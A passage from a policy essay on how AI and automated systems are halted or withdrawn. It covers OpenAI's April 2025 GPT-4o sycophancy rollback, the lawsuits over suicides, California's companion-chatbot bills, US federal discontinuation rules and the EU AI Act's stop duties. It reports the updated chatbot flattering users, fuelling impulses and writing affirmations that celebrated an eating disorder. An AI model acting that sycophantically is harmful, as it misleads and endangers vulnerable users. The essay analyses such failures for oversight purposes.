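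Waymo's recall of December 2025 shows that this remains normal practice. In Atlanta and Austin, Texas, its driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses while children could be getting on or off. Austin's school district counted about twenty cases and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, saying it was already improving the software. It then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for an update it had installed in November, and the fleet kept running. The district reported several more cases afterwards.

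The school district proposed a well-designed limited stop, confined to the dangerous places and hours, but had no power to impose it. San Francisco was in a similar position before the Cruise collision. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) recounts that the city had asked the Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before letting driverless taxis expand there. The commission approved the expansion, and the city had to rely on the state to intervene.

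Waymo's refusal is easier to defend if its cars are safer than human drivers. Its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. If that is right, taking the whole fleet off the road would send passengers back to more dangerous cars. That argument is weaker against stopping the cars for a few hours a day near school buses, where the software had a known fault.

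### What licensing adds

A regulator that licenses operators knows whom to order to stop. When the FAA grounded the MAX, it knew that 59 airlines operated 387 of the aircraft, including 74 at US airlines. To stop Cruise's driverless cars, California's DMV needed to notify only one company. Most AI systems have no register of operators. An agency that found a dangerous fault in a widely used model might not know which hospitals, banks or employers were using it.

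Licensed operators also have to report accidents and answer questions. This duty works only if the reports are complete, and both Boeing and Cruise left out the most important facts. But the duty let NHTSA punish Cruise for its omissions without proving that the car was defective. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which is a reason to require reports to more than one body.

Licensing matters most after a stop, because the operator then has to show that it is safe to resume. Until 13 March 2019, the FAA wanted proof of a common cause before it would ground the MAX. From that day, Boeing and the airlines had to prove that the aircraft was fit to fly, and uncertainty was a reason to keep it grounded. General AI rules rarely specify who must prove what before a stopped system resumes. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities suspend and withdraw systems, and Anthropic restored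 two suspended models in stages in 2026. But Perez found that none of the forty instruments he examined fully explains when operation may resume.

The same shift can prolong a false stop. A regulator that wrongly suspends a safe system has little to lose by asking for one more test, while the operator loses money every day and may run out before it can prove its case. A small company could not pay for the long wait that GM and Boeing could. Publishing the conditions for lifting the suspension at the start, and setting a deadline for the regulator to decide once the operator has met them, would reduce this risk without letting an unsafe system return early.

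## GPT-4o: a quick rollback and a slow retirement

No US agency licenses chatbots, so OpenAI had to decide for itself what to do when an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025. It replaced the update within five days of starting to release it. OpenAI took much longer to retire the underlying model, GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it a day later because paying customers objected, and retired it in February 2026. By then, several families were suing the company, alleging that the model had contributed to a relative's suicide.

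### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

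AI researchers call the result sycophancy. The updated model praised almost any idea, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks, but no test measured sycophancy. Its results on automated tests were generally good, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test users liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong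 call".

The rest took place over about a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions as a stopgap.
- **Monday 28 April:** They began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** The company published a short explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.
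- **Friday 2 May:** It published the longer account of its tests and its decision.

Most of what is known about the decision comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting it as an honest mistake. The testers' warning was vague, but holding the update back for a week would have done very little harm. The existing version was working, and OpenAI had not announced the update, so hardly anyone would have missed it. A company that held back every update somebody disliked would seldom improve anything, but even a vague warning can justify a delay that would do so little harm.

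### How a rollback works

A company runs a language model by loading its weights onto many servers and distributing users' messages among them. To roll back, engineers load the earlier weights and gradually move users' traffic to the servers running them, watching for errors. This is quick only if the company has kept the earlier version and the surrounding software still works with it. OpenAI took a day to roll back GPT-4o so that it could keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

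The stopgap on Sunday night was a change to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Engineers can change the prompt much faster than the model itself because they do not have to replace any weights. But the model keeps the tendencies it acquired in training, so new instructions may only partly suppress them.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers decide in advance what would trigger a restriction, who may order it, and what customers will use in the meantime. The paper addresses catastrophic risks, but its advice applies equally to a flattering chatbot. Short of a shutdown, a developer can block certain users, limit how much the model produces, filter its answers or forbid particular uses. All of this depends on controlling access to the model, so a developer that has published the weights cannot roll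 back the copies on other people's computers.

A rollback also does little good if the earlier version has the same fault. OpenAI returned users to the version of GPT-4o they had been using before 24 April, but its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing the company, died on 11 April, before the flawed update. Others whose families are suing died that summer, after the rollback. If the plaintiffs are right, GPT-4o was dangerous all along and the April update only made the problem easier to notice.

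OpenAI could have gone back to a model older than GPT-4o, but an older model may have faults that later training removed, and it lacks features that customers rely on. When a fault is that old, the company usually has to train a better model or withdraw the one it has.

### The new release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability, deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

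This corrects April's mistake, but the rules only cover releasing a model. They do not specify what evidence would make OpenAI withdraw a model already in use, or who would decide. OpenAI can also change the rules without anyone's permission.

No AI-specific law required OpenAI to roll back the update or adopt the new rules. Perez notes that Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. OpenAI acted because its users were complaining in public and it had an easy remedy.

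### Removal, return and retirement

In August 2025, users' complaints had the opposite effect and led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. The company had removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Only paying subscribers got it back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

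On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because most ChatGPT users did not pay and so could not choose it. Business customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still build products on it.

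OpenAI wrote that retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use, and it gave no safety reason. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that the company would withdraw a popular model because it was harmful.

Retiring GPT-4o hurt users who were attached to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, *AB 1988* (2026), quotes research finding that people value companion chatbots for emotional support, constant availability and freedom from judgement. Someone who is lonely or ill can lose something important when such a chatbot disappears overnight. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions before the retirement. These substitutes may have fewer safeguards than the original.

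But users' attachment to a model is poor evidence that it is good for them. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, cited in the committee's analysis, found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. People trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. A company that listens only to its customers will therefore tend to keep such a model, and the longer it keeps it, the more people will suffer when it retires it.

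Notice and a good replacement reduce that harm. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in 2026, and it now offers business customers a limited transition period when models change, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. But if a model is dangerous, a notice period prolongs the danger. A company could limit this by immediately blocking new users and anyone who has shown signs of crisis, while giving everyone else time to adjust.

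### What the plaintiffs allege

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after it restored GPT-4o, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November, four over deaths and three by people who say ChatGPT caused them delusions or other psychological harm. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid belief that his mother was a threat to him (Fortune, 2025).

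The plaintiffs in the November suits blame design features that they believe foster dependence, such as human-like mannerisms, flattery and a memory for intimate details. They also say that OpenAI knew enough to act. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They point out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about suicide. They also allege that in 2024 the company stopped telling its models to refuse such conversations and instructed them not to end the conversation. Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide, according to Tech Observer (2026).

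The suits rely on several legal theories:

- **Defective design.** In California a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed the consumer test, as described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness under this theory.
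- **Failure to warn.** The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI did not tell users about dangers it knew of or should have known of.
- **Negligence.** They argue that a reasonably careful company would have tested the model for longer, added safeguards or stopped supplying it. This comes closest to liability for a missed stop.

### OpenAI's defence and the courts so far

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the Raines by attributing Adam's death to his misuse of ChatGPT. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This is evidence against the claim that ChatGPT simply encouraged him, but also evidence that the system had repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

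OpenAI argues in a Florida suit over a mass shooting that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is harder to make when the company's software has flagged a user hundreds of times.

Causation is probably the plaintiffs' greatest difficulty. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 were typical, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the product had no effect, so the deaths alone are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused them. The plaintiffs also have the conversations, which are unusually detailed evidence, but a jury would still have to decide what would have happened without them.

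No court appears to have decided by late 2026 whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these deaths. In February, a judge combined twelve suits into the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI had supported combining them, while the Raines and the Adams estate objected. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case over the Adams killing, but only because the state cases would not resolve all its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits.

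In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle lawsuits with several families over similar deaths. The families included those of Sewell Setzer, 14, who died after becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, and Juliana Peralta, 13.

A court has ordered a stop on a much smaller scale, for one user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and a San Francisco judge ordered that it stay blocked, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The Raines want a broader order that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

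### Whether product law requires a recall

US law requires companies in some industries to recall dangerous products. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify owners and repair it for free. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of many household goods, but it is doubtful whether its statute covers a chatbot.

Judge-made law is more cautious. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, recognises a duty to warn buyers about some dangers that come to light after the sale. But it makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall or the seller began one voluntarily and did it carelessly. The institute reasoned that recalls are expensive and that agencies are better able than courts to judge when one is worthwhile.

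States differ on whether manufacturers have a duty to recall dangerous products. Michigan's highest court rejected a general duty to recall in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995). California's standard jury instructions allow a jury to find a manufacturer negligent if it learned of a danger after the sale and a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or modified the product.

These rules assume that the seller no longer has the product. But OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o and supplied every answer, so it could remove the model from ChatGPT for everyone at once without tracing buyers. A plaintiff may not need to rely on a duty to recall, and can argue instead that OpenAI was careless each day it kept supplying the model after learning of the danger. Withdrawing the model is also much less expensive than recalling a product, and expense is a major reason for legal caution about recalls. The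 main drawback is the loss to users who benefit from the model.

Courts are still deciding how far product law applies to software. Strict liability covers products but generally not services or ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit by Setzer's mother, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. If a chatbot is a product, a well-developed and sometimes punitive body of law applies to it (George Mason University, 2026).

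California's courts have not yet settled the same question for social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. That verdict helps the chatbot plaintiffs with their negligence claims, but it does not establish that software is a product. It also concerned how the companies designed their platforms, not whether they should have withdrawn them.

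### Companion-chatbot laws and the PAUSE Act

State legislators have begun to regulate what a chatbot does when a user is in crisis. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which can include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. An operator may not run one without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has a similar law. Neither law requires the operator to end a harmful conversation, so a chatbot can display a helpline number and continue the conversation.

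The PAUSE Act (AB 1988), introduced in February 2026 by California assemblymember Gail Pellerin, would have required a chatbot to stop responding after a user made two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. The bill defined these as statements that reasonably indicate, in context, that the user wants to harm themselves or others. The first would have prompted a warning and the details of a crisis line. After the second, the chatbot could not have responded again until a human moderator had read the exchange, decided whether to let the conversation resume, close the account or contact the authorities, and recorded the reasons.

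The sponsor, a mental health organisation, argued that chatbots are not equipped to care for people in crisis. The bill was based on the idea that suicidal crises are often brief, so an interruption can give the impulse time to pass. One of the men whose families are suing, a 23-year-old in Texas, messaged with ChatGPT for four hours before he died. The bill would probably have interrupted that conversation, though nobody can know whether that would have saved him.

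The bill could also have paused conversations unnecessarily. Someone who is venting or writing fiction might trigger a pause, and a stranger would then read their private conversation. Someone in real distress might lose their only company in the middle of the night. The original text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), set the pause at 20 minutes. The amended version replaced this with human review but set no deadline for it, so an understaffed company could have left a user cut off for days. A user could also open another account to get around a pause. OpenAI had banned the person who killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, but found out after the attack that she had opened a second account.

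OpenAI could have managed the reviewing. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. The plaintiffs' memorandum to the Superior Court of California puts its weekly US users at 67.7 million, which implies about eight million in California. About 12,000 of those would show such signs each week. If each case took 15 minutes, OpenAI would need about 75 full-time reviewers. A small company would have far fewer cases but would still need somebody on duty at night.

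Two Assembly committees approved the bill 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026), and the Assembly passed it in May. In the Senate, Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled, the last on 26 June, and the bill failed without a Senate vote.

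## The US rule that federal agencies must discontinue AI that fails minimum safeguards

Since 2024, US federal agencies have had to stop using AI for important decisions about people if certain safeguards are not in place. Private companies such as OpenAI, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves when to withdraw an AI system.

The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It first appeared under President Biden in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known by its number, M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which encourages agencies to adopt AI faster but still requires them to stop using AI that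 fails minimum safeguards.

### Which uses the rule covers

The 2025 memo applies to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects such things as people's rights, safety or access to government services. It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, deciding who gets benefits and detecting fraud. The 2024 memo covered a similar range under the names "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

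National security systems and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Defense Department has to follow the rule for its other systems but does not have to list them publicly.

Both memos also exclude any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt applied a fixed formula, so the memos would probably not cover an American version of it, even though it is the kind of scheme a discontinuation rule is meant to stop.

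### The minimum practices and the duty to stop

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect how staff will use it;
2. write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, which a reviewer from outside the development team comments on and an official signs to accept the risk;
3. monitor the system for errors and harm;
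4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

If a use of AI does not meet the minimum safeguards, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The agency's other duties continue, so a benefits office that switches off its model still has to process claims.

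Under most rules, a system can run until someone shows that it is harmful. The FAA, for example, wanted evidence of a common cause before it grounded the 737 MAX. Under OMB's rule, a missing test or assessment is enough to stop a system, and an agency that wants to keep using it must supply what is missing or justify an exception. This matters because people wronged by a government system often do not know that a computer was involved, and they cannot measure its error rate. But the rule can also stop a harmless system whose paperwork is late.

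The memo separately requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. But it sets no error rate or other fixed threshold, so each agency judges when the risk is too high. An agency could therefore complete all seven practices for a system that performs poorly and keep it running.

### Exceptions

An agency can lawfully keep using a system that lacks some of the safeguards if its chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint, grants a waiver. The procedure is the same in both memos:

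- **Grounds.** The officer must find in writing, after assessing the particular system, that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- **Scope.** The waiver covers one or more of the practices for a specific application. The officer may not delegate the decision to anyone more junior.
- **Duration.** There is no final expiry date, but the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid and can revoke it at any time.
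- **Publication.** The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its reasons, as far as law and government policy allow.

Some agencies have set stricter terms. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

The two memos differ more in the other ways they let an agency continue:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
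| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Extensions | Up to one year with OMB's approval, not renewable | No provision |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Who may decide that a listed use is not covered | Only the chief AI officer, who must report it to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the chief AI officer in writing |

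The 2025 memo has a shorter list of requirements, partly because it merges some of them, but it also drops some protections. The 2024 memo required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and usually to let them choose a human instead. The 2025 memo requires neither, though it keeps the right to an appeal. People who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to suspect an error.

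### Who is answerable

Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance and can waive the safeguards, but the 2025 memo also requires the officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". The official who signs to accept a system's risk may have a similar conflict, because OMB encourages agencies to choose someone who answers for the programme's results. That person knows what the system does but would also lose the most if it stopped.

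During consultation on the 2024 memo, some commenters wanted agencies to disclose which official was responsible for each significant decision or omission. OMB refused in its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), arguing that staff change and a fixed list would cause confusion. Others wanted OMB to tie agencies' funding to compliance. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not want to "precommit" to that one.

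OMB can check compliance through agencies' annual inventories of AI uses or by asking for their records. Agencies' independent inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can also investigate. But neither memo sets a penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and keeps using noncompliant AI. People affected by a system cannot enforce the rule, because the 2025 memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". They can still sue under other laws, for instance if an agency cuts off their benefits without due process.

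It may also be unclear who has the authority to switch a system off quickly. Arthur Sidney, a former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that agencies should settle this before they deploy a system. Otherwise, an employee who notices a fault may have to consult lawyers, purchasing staff, engineers and managers while the system keeps running.

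### The December 2024 deadline

OMB had proposed a deadline of August 2024 but moved it to December after many commenters called it too aggressive. By December, agencies had declared 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses. OMB gave 206 of them (91%) extra time, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, so the duty to stop took effect in December for at most 21 uses. The council, made up of agencies' chief information officers, did not report how many uses agencies had ended.

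According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70% by 16 December 2024, though these were among the practices for which agencies most often requested more time. Late submissions raised the number of covered uses to 351 by 23 January 2025, according to the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

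The extensions could not be renewed and should have run out by December 2025. But in April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the 2024 memo and gave agencies another year. A system that was not ready in 2024 could therefore run without the full safeguards until April 2026, two years after OMB first announced the rule.

### The April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, including 445 that were high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, many still in development.

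Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies' AI inventories omitted some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. A blank entry does not prove that the agency skipped the safeguard, and agencies began publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline, with several updating them later.

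FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had complied:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to development.
- The Department of Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" any use that fell short, but gave no number.
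- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.
- The State Department retired one high-impact pilot. Its two other high-impact uses had no information about appeals.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one high-impact use in operation, which did not yet meet all the requirements.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had published no update and did not answer.

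The Homeland Security omission is the most serious. The department's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had classed the app as high-impact, so it had to stop using the app if the safeguards were not in place, but the public could not tell whether they were. A budget dispute had partly shut down the department for more than 50 days. That may explain the missing update, but it would not explain continuing to use the app without the safeguards.

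FedScoop reported that few agencies were using waivers. Its one example was a waiver for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need one because the Department of Energy had classed it as not high-impact.

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9% of all AI uses in the 2025 inventory had been retired. But agencies drop software for many reasons, and this figure includes uses the rule never covered. The clearest evidence that the rule ended any AI uses is the handful of cases at Veterans Affairs, State and Labor.

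### A fraud-detection pilot at the Small Business Administration

In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. The system looks for fraud in the loans the government gave businesses during the pandemic. In July the SBA said it was expanding its work with Palantir.

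Detecting fraud against government services is on OMB's list, so the SBA had to presume that the system was high-impact. It could rebut that presumption in writing by showing that the output was not a principal basis for any significant decision. That argument might be fair if staff investigated every flagged loan from scratch. But a flag can determine whose loan gets investigated, and an investigation is serious for a small business owner.

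The SBA could instead have relied on the exemption for pilots, but only if its chief AI officer certified the pilot and the pilot stayed small and short. The exemption would be harder to defend if the July expansion included this system. If neither option applied, the SBA had to complete the seven practices or stop using the system.

The SBA's inspector general examined the matter in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA managers said the system was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The SBA had left the pilot out of its inventory, had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and had not convened the board that was supposed to govern its AI. The GAO had already criticised the agency in May for not consistently following the reporting rules.

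The inspector general made six recommendations, including a better process for classifying AI, and the SBA accepted them all. The inspector general did not recommend switching the system off in the meantime. By default, the rule requires agencies to stop using AI that fails the minimum safeguards, but the SBA could keep this system running while it worked out whether the rule applied.

### Avoiding the duty by reclassifying

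An agency that classifies an AI use as low-impact avoids both the safeguards and the duty to stop. Brookings matched inventory entries across two years and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop reports that the 2025 inventory includes another 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, although they are on OMB's list of those presumed to be high-impact.

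Agencies reclassify systems far more often than they issue waivers, probably because reclassifying is easier. By issuing a waiver, an agency admits that a risky system lacks a safeguard, and its chief AI officer has to recertify the waiver every year.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, encouraged agencies to read the rule narrowly in hiring. It advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, who thought "overly cautious" agencies were applying the safeguards to every use of AI in hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that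 a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will greatly influence who gets the job. He has the better argument where an official reads hundreds of summaries in a day, because a review that quick is unlikely to be independent.

Some reclassifications are reasonable, however. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two general-purpose Microsoft assistants at a laboratory, and these are unlikely to be used to decide anyone's rights. Brookings also found that 85% of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, and that could be matched across the two years, kept a high-impact label in 2025. Because agencies publish their classifications, outsiders can count and challenge them, although publication does not help with a system that an agency leaves out altogether.

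Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would close most of the loophole, but it would also cover many trivial tools, and agencies with few technical staff might spend less time on the dangerous ones as a result.

### Ending useful services

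A fixed deadline can also force an agency to shut down AI that works. For example, a hospital that misses the deadline for its impact assessment may harm patients by switching off software that helps doctors find tumours. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with less money may struggle to build the same safeguards as others. These agencies could lose good systems because they lack the staff to document them.

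When OMB granted extensions in 2024, it considered whether a shutdown would interrupt critical government work. The 2024 memo also made agencies responsible for retiring existing systems safely, without significant disruption to essential services. A chief AI officer can keep the tumour software running by waiving its impact assessment, as long as the agency publishes the reason. Agencies also had plenty of notice of the deadlines, and FedScoop's reporting on them does not identify any valuable service that ended because of the rule.

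The exceptions have so far been generous enough that the larger concern is agencies continuing to use AI they should have stopped. OMB could have limited the 2024 extensions to systems whose loss would interrupt an essential service, and let the others go offline until their assessments were finished. Agencies have little reason to finish assessments on time if they expect nearly every extension request to be granted.

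## The European Union's AI Act: duties to suspend, withdraw and recall

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to private companies as well as public bodies. It requires the provider and the deployer of a dangerous AI system to stop it, and lets public authorities order a stop if they don't. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on providers and deployers until December 2027 at the earliest.

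Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing and deciding who gets credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### An example: a biased credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank (the deployer) buys a credit-scoring system from a software vendor (the provider). Each month, 500 creditworthy people from an ethnic minority apply for a loan. The system wrongly rejects 14% of them, compared with 4% of other creditworthy applicants, so about 50 people a month are denied a loan because of the fault.

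The bank may not notice, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It has to infer the fault from other evidence, such as minority borrowers repaying more reliably than other borrowers with the same score. It may also lack data on ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets deployers process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but does not oblige them to check for bias.

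### The vendor's duty to build in a stop control

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which must bring it to a halt "in a safe state" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*, part of the European Commission's guide to the Act). Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a single decision.

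This duty requires the vendor to provide a way to stop the system. It doesn't depend on any triggering event, and the vendor must meet it before selling the system. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a vendor with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

Stopping a credit-scoring system is technically easy, since the bank only has to stop sending it applications. Deciding what counts as a safe state is harder, and Perez notes that the Act does not define the term. If 2,000 applications are pending, a safe state presumably means that loan officers take them over. Rejecting them all or leaving them unanswered for months would be worse. But Article 14 does not require the bank to keep enough loan officers to take them over.

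A single stop button works less well for AI agents. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. If the bank's system were an agent that also sent letters and updated credit records, stopping the model would not recall the letters or correct the records, and instructions already issued might still take effect. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

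### The bank's duty to suspend use

Suppose the bank's analysts notice the difference in repayment. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The Act sets no specific deadline for the suspension. The bank faces the same maximum fine as the vendor.

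"Risk" here means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act borrows the term from general EU product law, which covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Fifty wrongful rejections a month along ethnic lines would probably qualify, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. If the system wrongly rejected 5% of the minority instead of 14%, the difference would be five people a month, which could easily be due to chance. The Act does not specify how large a difference obliges the bank to stop using the system.

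The duty covers only the bank's own use. If twenty other banks have bought the same system, they can keep using it until they have their own reason to suspect a risk, or until the vendor or an authority intervenes.

### The vendor's duty to correct, disable or recall

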